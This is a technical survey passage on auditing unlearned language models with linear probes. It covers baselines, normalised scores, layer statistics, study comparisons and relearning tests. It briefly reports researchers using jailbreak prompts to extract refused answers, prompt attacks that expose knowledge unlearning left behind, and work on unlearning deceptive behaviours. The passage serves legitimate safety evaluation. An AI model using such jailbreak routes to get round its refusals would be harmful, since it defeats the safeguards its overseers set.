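A linear probe can learn general multiple-choice heuristics from its labels. O'Brien and colleagues trained small changes to a model's hidden states on 32 questions so that it would answer correctly. On models pretrained without most of the relevant biology, this worked surprisingly well in the multiple-choice format but failed when the model had to score each answer separately. They suspect the 32 questions taught general heuristics for multiple choice. A probe trained on half of WMDP-Bio sees about 20 times as many labelled questions.

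The check that takes the least compute is a classifier trained on the text alone, without a language model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* trains one on three- to five-character strings from short written scenarios. For WMDP-Bio, an auditor could use the same kind of strings from each answer option, plus the option's length. A control closer to the probe is to delete the question from each prompt, run the unlearned model on the rest, and train the same probe on those hidden states. Subtracting this probe's score from the score on full prompts gives the part that requires the question.

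The probe normally reads the last token, the colon after "Answer". The input embedding of that token is identical for every question, so a control probe trained on it could only pick the most common answer position. Averaging the embeddings over the whole prompt doesn't work either, because the average does not depend on the order of the options. One solution is to average within each option and concatenate the four averages, which gives $4 \times 4096 = 16{,}384$ features for Zephyr. RMU does not change the embeddings, so this control gives the same score before and after unlearning.

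### A reference model that never learned the material

The options-only probe does not control for general knowledge that helps with the full question. A retain-only model controls for both that knowledge and cues in the answer options. For WMDP, the closest substitutes are the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining data. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the last phase of training it restored some documents that a classifier judged harmless.

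| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio (%) | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

(The strong-filter row does not quite add up. Its two subsets imply 39.3% overall.)

These scores come from the models' own answers, not from probes, but a probe on a filtered model could exploit the same shortcuts. So a model that lacks the knowledge probably scores nearer 40% than 25% on WMDP-Bio, and about 34% on the robust questions. The same filtered models score at chance when they judge each answer without seeing the others, which suggests that most of their advantage over chance comes from comparing options. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not seem to lower their scores much. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the weakly filtered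 model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the relevant biology removed, its score on the robust questions rose by only 2 points, as did the unfiltered model's.

RMU's score on Zephyr, 31.2%, is well below 40%. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but RMU may have disrupted ordinary test-taking as well as the knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model answers 29% of the questions correctly and a probe on its hidden states gets 38%. If a model that never learned virology scores 40%, the 9-point gap, commonly read as hidden knowledge of virology, may reflect only the skill of comparing options, which the unlearned model can no longer use.

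Filtering is an imperfect substitute, since a blocklist misses some documents and removes some harmless biology. Still, an auditor can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the reference, because both have the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens. TOFU has a true retain-only model, so it needs no substitute. However, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that even this model answers a considerable share of questions about the forgotten authors correctly, possibly because the invented authors resemble one another.

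### The normalised score

Let $O$, $U$ and $R$ be the accuracies of the same type of probe, fitted separately to the original, unlearned and retain-only models and tested on the same held-out questions. The *normalised score* is

$$S = \frac{U - R}{O - R}$$

A value of $S=0$ means the answers are no more decodable than in a model that never learned them, and $S=1$ means the probe decodes them as well as it did before unlearning. J-Access, a hidden-state score based on a fixed readout, uses the same scaling.

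An experiment on image classifiers shows the effect of the retain-only term. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes a network forget one of ten image classes, then trains a linear probe on all ten classes using the network's frozen features. The probe's accuracy on the forgotten class is 98.2% on the original network. It is still 45.1% on a network retrained without that class, because features learned from the other nine classes help to recognise the tenth. Two unlearning methods, SSD and POUR-P, cut the network's own accuracy on the class to zero, but the probe still scores 70.2% and 83.4%. Measured from the 10% chance level, these scores suggest that 68% and 83% of the original signal survives. The normalised scores, measured from the retrained network's 45.1%, are 47% and 72%, which are lower but still well above zero.

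In other cases, comparing with the reference model can reverse the conclusion. The numbers below are invented and describe one unlearning method applied to two topics, each with 637 held-out four-option questions.

| Invented example | Original $O$ | Unlearned $U$ | Retain-only $R$ | Share left, measured from 25% | Normalised score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 62% | 41% | 40% | 43% | 5% |
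| Topic B | 62% | 36% | 28% | 30% | 24% |

The unlearned model scored less above chance on topic A than on topic B. Compared with the retain-only model, unlearning removed almost all of the signal on A and left about a quarter of it on B. The raw score was higher on A only because those questions were easier to guess.

Each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the difference $U-R$ has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 1-point difference on topic A is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the 8-point difference on topic B is about three standard errors. Because both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question will often give a smaller standard error. The ratio $S$ also becomes unstable when $O$ and $R$ are close. If the original model beats the retain-only model by only 5 points, an error of 2.7 points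 in the numerator moves $S$ by more than 0.5.

### Probes that beat the model's own answers

A probe's accuracy can differ from the model's own even when nobody has unlearned the model, so the common argument that such a gap shows concealed knowledge has to be checked against the original model. Besides the 19.6-point gap on TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues found a gap of 29.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about age stereotypes.

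Their explanation is that the models know the correct answer but prefer to give a definite one. On the stereotype questions, "undetermined" is correct about half the time, but Llama picks it only 13–27% of the time, while the probes pick it 38–51% of the time. The training labels may also have taught the probe how often "undetermined" is correct. Under either explanation, the gap is unrelated to unlearning.

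On Park and colleagues' five knowledge benchmarks, the gap ranged from −0.6 to +3.4 points across Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B, so a large gap on WMDP-Bio in an unlearned model would be unusual. An auditor should still subtract the original model's gap, then check that a model that never learned the material couldn't produce the remaining gap.

The probe can also be trained on labels from other subjects. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses this design on models trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that no longer uses some of its rules. The probe is trained only on sequences that follow the kept rules and tested on the deleted ones. It succeeds only if the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones. On exam questions, though, a probe can learn "pick the longest option" as easily from history questions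 as from biology questions, so the result still needs the options-only control.

### The luckiest of 32 layers

A probe that guesses on the 637 test questions scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.72 points, so at a layer chosen in advance it would exceed 27.8% only one time in 20. If the auditor instead fits a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best, that best score would average about $25 + 2.07 \times 1.72 \approx 28.6\%$ even with no signal at any layer, because the largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. It would exceed 30.1% one time in 20.

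Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the output of the one before, and neighbouring probes tend to make similar errors. The true threshold is therefore probably between 27.8% and 30.1%. To estimate it with a permutation test, the auditor shuffles the answers across questions, refits all 32 probes, records the best accuracy and repeats this 200 times. The best accuracy on the real answers should be higher than at least 95% of the shuffled results. The test requires 6,400 probe fits but no further runs of the language model, since its hidden states are already saved.

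The threshold can be high when the test data are few or repetitive. Rupa and Andy used 200 permutations for the best of five depths in a small model with two classes, and the 95th percentile was 92.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their test contains 24 near-copies of each passage, so a probe fitted to random labels probably gets most copies right or wrong together. The statistic also includes a correction that raises chance scores.

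That correction concerns the direction of a two-class probe. If a probe labels correct answers "incorrect" and incorrect ones "correct" 90% of the time, its accuracy is 10%, but anyone who reverses its predictions gets 90%. The corrected accuracy is

$$\text{acc}^{\pm} = \max(\text{acc},\, 1-\text{acc})$$

A probe can score far below chance when its training and test data differ, for example when it learns a direction on retained subjects and unlearning has reversed that direction for the forgotten subject. In their work on probe-geometry alignment, a training method that targets the probe's direction, Rupa and Andy warn that an auditor who quotes raw accuracy would then report that the knowledge was erased even though the classes are still separable.

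Correcting a below-chance score by flipping the probe's answers also turns unlucky guesses into above-chance scores. After correction, a probe that guesses at random averages about 52.8% on 200 two-class questions and about 59% on 20. The probe's score should therefore be compared with permuted-label scores corrected in the same way. The correction does not work for questions with four options, where a score of 10% shows that the probe avoids the right answer but not which of the three options it did not choose is right.

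### What a probe measures

The most basic objection to probing comes from information theory. A hidden state $h$ is a function of the prompt $x$ and the model's fixed weights. By the data-processing inequality, a function of $x$ cannot contain more information about the correct answer $y$ than $x$ does:

$$I(y;h) \le I(y;x)$$

Each question has one correct answer, so the prompt determines $y$. If no two prompts share a hidden state, $h$ determines $y$ too. This would be true of the original model, the unlearned model, the retain-only model and even a model with random weights. In this sense all four models contain the answers in full, and a powerful enough probe with unlimited labels could learn virology by itself.

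*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) instead defines *control functions*, which discard part of a representation, and uses them to measure how much information the discarded part contributed. Its main example removes context, leaving something like a word's input embedding. The embedding control for exam questions similarly measures what information the words provide before any layer has processed them.

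The objection limits what a probe score means in an audit, but the score is still useful. A linear probe measures how easily a simple function, fitted to a few hundred labels, can find the answer. It cannot learn virology from 636 questions. If it picks the right option on held-out questions about other facts, and the shortcut controls do not, something in the model's weights must have connected those questions to their answers. This conclusion holds only if the test questions don't cover any of the training facts.

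A second objection concerns Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which would make control accuracy depend only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this claim in *Probing via Prompting*, using GPT-2 and an untrained copy with random weights. Besides ordinary probes, they trained a sequence of input vectors that prompts the model itself to name the part of speech.

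| Accuracy (%) | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity (points) | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

By selectivity, the learned prompt is the worst of the three probes. It looks best when the probes are tested on an untrained model, because there it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while the two classifiers learn a good deal from random features. Accuracy on the random tags also falls sharply for all three when the model is untrained, so this accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

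Selectivity could mislead an audit that compares a model before and after unlearning. RMU pulls every hazardous token towards one vector, which could make words harder to tell apart. Control accuracy would then fall, and selectivity could rise even though the model had gained no knowledge. Hewitt and Liang similarly attribute the difference in selectivity between ELMo's layers to how easily a probe can decode word identity. It is probably safest to use control tasks to choose a probe design for one fixed model, and reference models to compare models. A randomly initialised model can also serve as a reference, but its score need not be zero. In Rupa and Andy's memorisation test on Pythia-70M, the average gap was 19 points with random weights and 32 after pretraining.

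Randomising the hidden states instead of the labels would not solve the problem with exam questions, because both controls break the link between question and answer, and neither can detect that the longest option is usually right. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two controls are equivalent if the randomisation is genuine.

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed scoring probes by *description length* instead of accuracy. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who already has the hidden states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that this measures how easily a property can be extracted rather than whether it can be. In one version, the sender transmits a first block of answers at 2 bits each, enough to name one of four options.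 Both sides train a probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one. Each answer then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave it. Both sides then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue.

Without a useful probe, encoding WMDP-Bio's 1,273 answers takes 2,546 bits. If two models have the same final probe accuracy but one reaches it with fewer labels, its answers can be encoded in fewer bits. This could matter for unlearning, since knowledge that a probe needs 600 labels to find may differ from knowledge it finds with 50.

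The weakness of description length is that it heavily penalizes overconfidence. A correct answer to which the probe gave a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits, more than three times as many as a guess would, and probes with thousands of features trained on a few hundred questions are often overconfident. *Cosine Misleads* reports a related problem on V\*Bench. For several of its models, the probe's average log-loss was worse than that from predicting how often each letter is correct, so the estimated information in the hidden states was zero. An auditor with only a few hundred questions could instead train the probe on 50, 100, 200, 400 and 636 of them and report the held-out accuracy each time, for both the unlearned and the retain-only model.

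## What linear probes have found in unlearned models, by method and layer

In 2024, two groups trained linear probes on unlearned language models. One group decoded the forgotten knowledge about as well as before unlearning, and the other decoded almost none of it at any layer. Later studies suggest both may be right, because the unlearning methods changed the models in very different ways.

### Harry Potter and WMDP

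In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The fine-tuning text replaced details specific to the books with generic content. When Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 grade how much knowledge of the books appeared in the models' continuations, the unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

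Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions with two options each. Every question had an easy version and a hard version, in which the wrong answer was more plausible. They trained one probe per layer on the last token's hidden state, for both the original and unlearned models. The probes were about equally accurate for the two models on the easy questions, but slightly less accurate for the unlearned model on the hard ones.

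The unlearned model had hardly lost the ability to answer, so this is a less clear case of suppression than it looks. Its accuracy on the two-option questions was close to the original's, and it did better than the original on short-answer trivia. The probes therefore added little to what the model's answers already showed. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the grades GPT-4 gave fell so far partly because the fine-tuning taught the model to avoid vocabulary specific to the books, which the two-option questions don't require.

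The probes were also more accurate than Llama-2's own answers, even on the original model's hidden states, where unlearning can't explain the gap. Llama-2 may handle the two-option format badly, or the wrong options GPT-4 wrote may have a recognisable style that a probe can learn. A classifier trained on the text alone would have helped to separate these explanations. Lynch and colleagues also tried probes trained without labels, which search for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a question's two possible answers. These were less stable across layers, and on hard questions they barely matched the models' own accuracy.

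Li and colleagues got the opposite result on RMU versions of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Their four-way probes scored only slightly above 25% at every layer, on both biology and cybersecurity. Unlike the Harry Potter model, these models had lost accuracy in the format that the probe used. Yi-34B's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on biology and from 49.7% to 29.0% on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

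A score so close to 25% is odd, though, since even the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored about 40% on WMDP-Bio. Either RMU damaged the model's general test-taking ability along with its virology knowledge, or the probes were too weak to find the cues that make many of the questions guessable. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that multiple-choice probes may also miss answers that a decoder trained to write free text can recover from the same hidden states.

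### ELM, RMU and RepNoise under the same probe

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, applied Li and colleagues' probe to three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. One was their own, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the model's own sense of what expert text looks like. Let $X$ be a hazardous document, $c_-$ a prefix announcing that a bioweapons specialist wrote it, and $c_+$ a prefix announcing that a novice did. ELM trains the model towards the distribution

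$$P^{\text{erased}}(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X\mid c_+)}{P(X\mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $P$ is the original model's probability and $\eta$ sets the strength (500 in their experiments). Tokens that are more likely under the novice prefix gain probability, and tokens that are more likely under the expert prefix lose it. A retain term holds the model to its original behaviour on other text. The training changes only small adapters in layers 4 to 7.

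RepNoise, the third method, pushes the hidden states of harmful text towards random noise.

| Zephyr-7B | Own accuracy, biology (%) | Own accuracy, cybersecurity (%) | Probe accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | |
| RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | Low on both topics |
| RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | Partial retention, mostly on cybersecurity |
| ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | Low on both topics |

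For RepNoise, the probe mostly confirms that some knowledge remains, which is already clear from the model's answers. On cybersecurity questions, the unlearned model still scores 12.7 points above chance, compared with 19.3 for the original model.

The RMU row is weaker confirmation of the earlier result than it seems, because Gandikota and colleagues probed the same Zephyr weights that Li and colleagues had released. They also ran RMU on Llama-3-8B, which still answered 49.4% of the biology questions correctly afterward. They probed only Zephyr, so the low probe scores may not hold for other models.

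ELM's low probe scores are harder to attribute to activation scale than RMU's. Both methods produce unusual activations on hazardous text in the early layers. RMU's activation norms stay abnormal through every later layer, which can interfere with a probe fitted to raw hidden states. ELM's norms return to normal in the middle layers, but probe scores there are still low.

Even so, when Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned the ELM model on the forget set, its biology accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, a recovery of 36%. Its cybersecurity accuracy rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%. The low probe scores may also depend on the prompt, since *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that Hindi filler text raised probe accuracy on ELM models.

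### The layer profile

Where an unlearning method edits the model largely determines the shape of the probe curve. Each layer adds something to the hidden states it receives. Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden states of all tokens after layer $\ell$, and $f_j$ the function that computes what layer $j$ adds:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} f_j(h_{j-1})$$

Suppose unlearning changes the weights of layer $k$ alone, so that $f_k$ becomes $f'_k$. Before layer $k$, the hidden states are identical to the original model's. From layer $k$ onwards, they differ by

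$$h'_\ell - h_\ell = \big[f'_k(h_{k-1}) - f_k(h_{k-1})\big] + \sum_{j=k+1}^{\ell}\big[f_j(h'_{j-1}) - f_j(h_{j-1})\big]$$

The term before the sum is the edit. The sum is its effect on later layers, which keep the same weights but receive different input.

On Zephyr, RMU changes only layers 5 to 7. Park and colleagues found that in ordinary models the right option becomes decodable around the middle layers, after the point of RMU's edit. RMU therefore corrupts the input to the layers that would normally compare the options. Even if layers 8 to 32 held every fact they held before, they might add nothing useful, and a probe could score near chance at every layer. Low probe accuracy across layers is evidence about what the model computes on these prompts, but much weaker evidence about what the later layers' weights contain.

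*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found that RMU and NPO leave traces in the intermediate activations that persist to the final layer. A classifier trained only on the models' written responses distinguished unlearned models from the originals with over 90% accuracy on WMDP questions. So it can be easy to detect that a model has undergone unlearning even when the right answer can't be decoded.

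When an unlearning method edits only layers near the output, the layers below the edit are unchanged, so a probe there must score exactly what it would on the original model. A high score in those layers would therefore appear even if the method were very good at stopping the model from answering.

### Editing early and late: the athletes experiment

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied facts about which sport an athlete plays, using 1,567 athletes in three sports and the models Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In the intact models, probes for the correct sport improve steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two, roughly the first quarter of the network. Guo and colleagues call this stage fact lookup. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer at the last token.

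They fine-tuned each model to name one of the two wrong sports for each of 16 or 64 athletes, changing only selected components. One version edited the MLPs of the fact-lookup layers. Others edited the components that two standard techniques, causal tracing and attribution patching, rank as most important for the final output. In Gemma-7B, both techniques favoured later MLPs.

Guo and colleagues trained the probes on athletes whose facts the editing was meant to preserve, then applied them to the edited athletes, so the training data contained no answers from the forget set. After the output-based edits, the probes still predicted the original sport almost 100% of the time in early layers, and in Gemma-2-9B their accuracy stayed at 100% across many layers after attribution patching. They predicted the original sport least often after the fact-lookup edits, with accuracy falling towards zero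 in later layers.

The probes scored zero, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three sports, because the edit had written a specific wrong sport in place of the athlete's real one. By the end of the network, they picked the new sport nearly every time. Zero accuracy therefore does not mean that the hidden states lost all information about the real sport. This overwriting differs from the scrambling that RMU aims for.

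There are two reasons to discount the probe comparison. The near-perfect scores in early layers after edits to late layers are partly guaranteed, as the algebra above implies. Guo and colleagues also used probes to choose the fact-lookup layers, so it is unsurprising that editing those layers hurts probes most. Their other tests don't have this problem. In a related experiment, they made the models unlearn the sport of every basketball player, without teaching them a new one, and then asked for the sport in two formats.

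| Components edited | Accuracy on basketball players, sentence completion (%) | Accuracy on basketball players, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |

The edit guided by attribution patching produced perfect forgetting in the training format, but most of the knowledge was still available through multiple-choice questions. One would expect this if the early layers still supplied the sport and the edit had blocked one way of using it. With the fact-lookup edit, the forgetting persisted in both formats.

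Relearning tests gave similar results. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on the true sports of half the forgotten athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing and about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Editing the whole model, all MLPs or random components was competitive with fact lookup on this test, even though most of these baselines had much higher peak probe scores in early layers. The probe curves distinguished the methods with the most and least recovery better than those in between.

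*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) found a similar pattern for unlearned behaviours. It trained logistic probes at every eighth layer from 8 to 64 in two reasoning models, QwQ and R1. The probes separated two contrasting versions of each held-out prompt with 93–99% accuracy after unlearning, compared with 99% before. The direction separating the versions barely changed at layer 8, but at layer 56 the average position of one version along the original direction went from +176 to −171 on QwQ and from +210 to −126 on R1.

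The high accuracy isn't good evidence that the deceptive tendency survived, because the two versions differ in their text and almost any model that still processes its prompt will represent the difference. A more relevant probe, meant to predict which items would make the original model give in, had an AUROC of at most 0.68 on QwQ and 0.58 on R1, where 0.5 is guessing. The study draws no conclusion from it. The reversal at layer 56 is more informative, because it suggests that unlearning mostly changed how late layers use a distinction that early layers still make.

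### A test with a never-taught reference

Unlike the knowledge studies above, *Compared to What?* (2026) compares its probe with models that never learned the facts. It calibrates each diagnostic on models that hold a set of injected facts, models that were never taught them, and models that hold the facts but suppress them. Like the normalised score, its scale runs from 0 (never taught) to 1 (fully present).

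The suppressed models are the most useful part of the design because they show whether the probe can find hidden knowledge when it is there. At the 21st layer, they scored between 0.78 and 1.00, while models unlearned with NPO scored between 0.01 and 0.11 and the RMU model scored 0.00. The probes' raw accuracy on the forgotten entities was 10% for both the RMU model and the never-taught reference, and 11–17% for the NPO models.

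This is the best evidence so far that NPO and RMU can remove a linearly decodable signal. The controls make it unlikely that the probe was just too weak to find the signal, at least for the kind of suppression the study built. However, RMU left a partial trace in the middle layers, at 0.59 on the same scale, which an auditor who looked only at block 21 would have missed. Fine-tuning on half of the entities also raised accuracy on the other half much more in the unlearned models than in a never-taught model. The study therefore warns that a probe score at the reference level does not imply that the knowledge is gone.

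NPO's low scores also suggest that methods which train on outputs can change hidden states. NPO's loss depends only on the probability of the unwanted answer, but its gradient reaches every layer that isn't frozen, so long enough training may remove the signal from earlier layers too.

### Image classifiers and refused questions

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) report in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that linear probes recover near-original accuracy from the hidden features of image-classification networks unlearned with many leading methods. They attribute this to a mismatch between the features and the classifier, the last layer, which turns features into class scores. The features still separate the forgotten class from the others, but the classifier's weights no longer line up with them.

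To support this, they show that changing only a classifier's last layer can give the same result. Their argument assumes neural collapse, a pattern in well-trained classifiers in which the features of all images in a class cluster tightly around their average. Under that assumption, changing the last layer can reduce accuracy on the forgotten class almost to zero while preserving accuracy on the rest. The language-model equivalent would be to change only the output matrix $W$, which would leave every hidden state unchanged.

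Gao and colleagues' result is consistent with the RMU findings. RMU changes hidden states early and directly, so there is no reason to expect damage only in the last layer. High probe accuracy on images should also be compared with that of a retrained network, as *Erased, but Not Gone* showed.

Refusal training is a closer comparison, because it changes what a language model writes without trying to remove knowledge. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) studied Gemma-2 9B and 2B and Yi-6B-Chat. The researchers asked for numbers that the models usually decline to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They obtained the models' answers with jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around refusals) and used them as labels.

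For each attribute, the probe was a linear regression that predicted the number the jailbroken model had given. Its input was the hidden state at the last token of a harmless sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, rather than a hidden state from the jailbreak prompt. On Gemma-2 9B, the correlation between predicted and actual answers on held-out examples was around 0.7 for most attributes and sometimes above 0.9. Correlations were significantly lower on the two smaller models, though many were around 0.6.

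These correlations are from the best layer, a choice that favours layers that scored well by chance, and a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variance. The labels are the model's own answers, and many of the questions have no reliable true answer. A probe could predict these labels from a related feature, such as how rich a country is, without finding a stored number. The study is good evidence that refused answers can be predicted from hidden states, but weaker evidence that the model stores each answer.

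Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models and applied them unchanged to the instruction-tuned models. On many attributes these probes did about as well as probes trained directly on the tuned models, so tuning had left the original directions largely in place for those attributes. They did much worse in some cases, especially for political figures and invented names. The probes' predictions also correlated with the models' choices in pairwise comparisons, such as which of two countries has more income inequality. This suggests that the models use the information, but Shrivastava and Holtzman did not intervene on the hidden states to test this.

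### The results side by side

| Method and model | What the probe predicts | Probe result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Right option of two, 1,239 questions, every layer | Equal to the original on easy questions, slightly lower on hard ones | Original model |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B | Right option of four, WMDP biology and cybersecurity, every layer | Slightly above 25% | Chance level |
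| ELM, Zephyr-7B | Same as for RMU | Near 25% | Chance level, RMU and RepNoise |
| RepNoise, Zephyr-7B | Same as for RMU | Partial retention, mostly on cybersecurity | Chance level, RMU and ELM |
| Late or output-based edits, Gemma and Llama-3 | Athlete's original sport out of three, every layer | Almost 100% in early layers | Other edits; labels from retained athletes |
| Fact-lookup edits, same models | Same as above | Lowest of the edits, falling towards 0% | Other edits; labels from retained athletes |
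| NPO and RMU on injected facts | Facts about forgotten entities | 0.01–0.11 for NPO and 0.00 for RMU at block 21 (0 = never taught, 1 = fully present) | Never-taught, suppressed and fully taught models |
| Unlearned deceptive behaviour, QwQ and R1 | Which of two prompt versions the model read | 93–99%, against 99% before | Original model |
| Unlearned image classifiers | Image class | Near the original accuracy | Original network |
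| Refusal training, Gemma-2 9B | The model's own jailbroken answer | Correlation around 0.7 at the best layer | Probes transferred from the base model |

The scores in different rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies differ in chance level, labels and training data. Chance is 50% for the Harry Potter questions, 25% for WMDP and about 33% for the athletes, while the refusal study reports correlations, which have no chance accuracy. A probe on prompt versions only has to detect something in the prompt, but a WMDP probe needs the model to have computed which option is right. The athlete probes were trained on retained facts and tested on edited ones, whereas the WMDP probes were trained on the forgotten topic itself.

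Most of the studies also plot probe accuracy across layers without giving the values, so a result such as Li and colleagues' cannot be converted into a normalised score, even with a reference from the filtered models. These rows do not show that RMU removes knowledge more thoroughly than the Harry Potter fine-tuning, because the studies differ in the original model, the questions and the number of options as well as the method.

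Comparisons within one study are safer. One study tested ELM, RMU and RepNoise with the same questions and probe on versions of one model, and the athlete experiment did the same for its different edits. NPO and RMU have been compared with a never-taught model only on injected facts. It is still unknown whether their probe scores would fall to the same level on knowledge that appeared thousands of times in pretraining.

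## Measuring the recovery that the probe is meant to predict

Testing whether a probe predicts recovery requires measuring the same model again after trying to restore the knowledge. There are several ways to measure recovery, and they can rank the same unlearned models differently.

### Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing on others

Higher accuracy after fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forget set doesn't show that the model had retained the facts, because the training teaches them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem with a method called Retraining on T. They split the forgotten facts at random into two sets, T and V, unlearn both, then fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone and test it on V. If unlearning hid all the facts behind one shared mechanism, undoing it for T should also undo it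 for V, so accuracy on V should rise. Accuracy on V should not rise if unlearning removed the facts, provided that the V facts can't be inferred from the T facts.

Their standard for removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal requires

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as before. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, but high accuracy on V means that it is well above zero.

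Deeb and Roger used four datasets: the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, WMDP without near-duplicate questions, and randomly generated birthdays of invented people. Their filter for overlapping facts kept only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157. They unlearned from plain-text statements and retrained on multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should affect a fact in every format.

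They tested GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and tuned each method so that it cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. Retraining on T brought accuracy on V close to its original level. Their headline figure is a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T}}{\text{original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining}}$$

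After retraining, the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the original model's was above 88% in every test. This ratio makes recovery look larger than the share of the accuracy gap closed does, because it does not start from zero. If the original model scores 70% after retraining, an unlearned model that only guesses, and so scores 25%, has a ratio of 36%. One that climbs from 30% to 61.6% has a ratio of 88% but has closed 79% of the gap. Even 79% would be a poor result for an unlearning method.

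The birthdays are the best check that the test measures recovery and not new learning. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen them, and its accuracy on V never exceeded 31.2%. The 6 points above chance may be luck, because they tried six learning rates, recorded accuracy after each of six passes through the data and kept the best result on V itself. The highest of 36 independent scores from random guessing on 157 questions averages about 32%. The same selection raises the other scores by a few points, but it affects the ratio less because the original model's score is selected the same way.

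The other datasets lack this control. Training on hundreds of WMDP questions might also teach a model to prefer long options, which would raise accuracy on V without recovering any biology. Random birthdays have no such shortcut, and the ratio was above 88% there too, so shortcuts can't be the whole explanation.

Deeb and Roger also tested their method on a model they knew was hiding facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the upper half, so the facts had to be intact in the lower layers. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 32%, and retraining on T raised it to 92%. A low score on V is weaker evidence of removal than a high score is of hiding. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might recover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden, and the test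 would wrongly suggest that they had been removed.

### Unrelated text and rephrased prompts

A second design fine-tunes the unlearned model on text unrelated to the forgotten topic. It meets the condition that Łucki and colleagues set, since the new data can't supply the answers. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) compares training text of high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten topic, down to the meaningless filler "Lorem ipsum". It found that highly related text brought back more of the original answers, while the filler could improve the answers slightly. The weakness of this design is that almost any further training can repair general damage from unlearning, and the repaired model will also answer the forgotten questions better.

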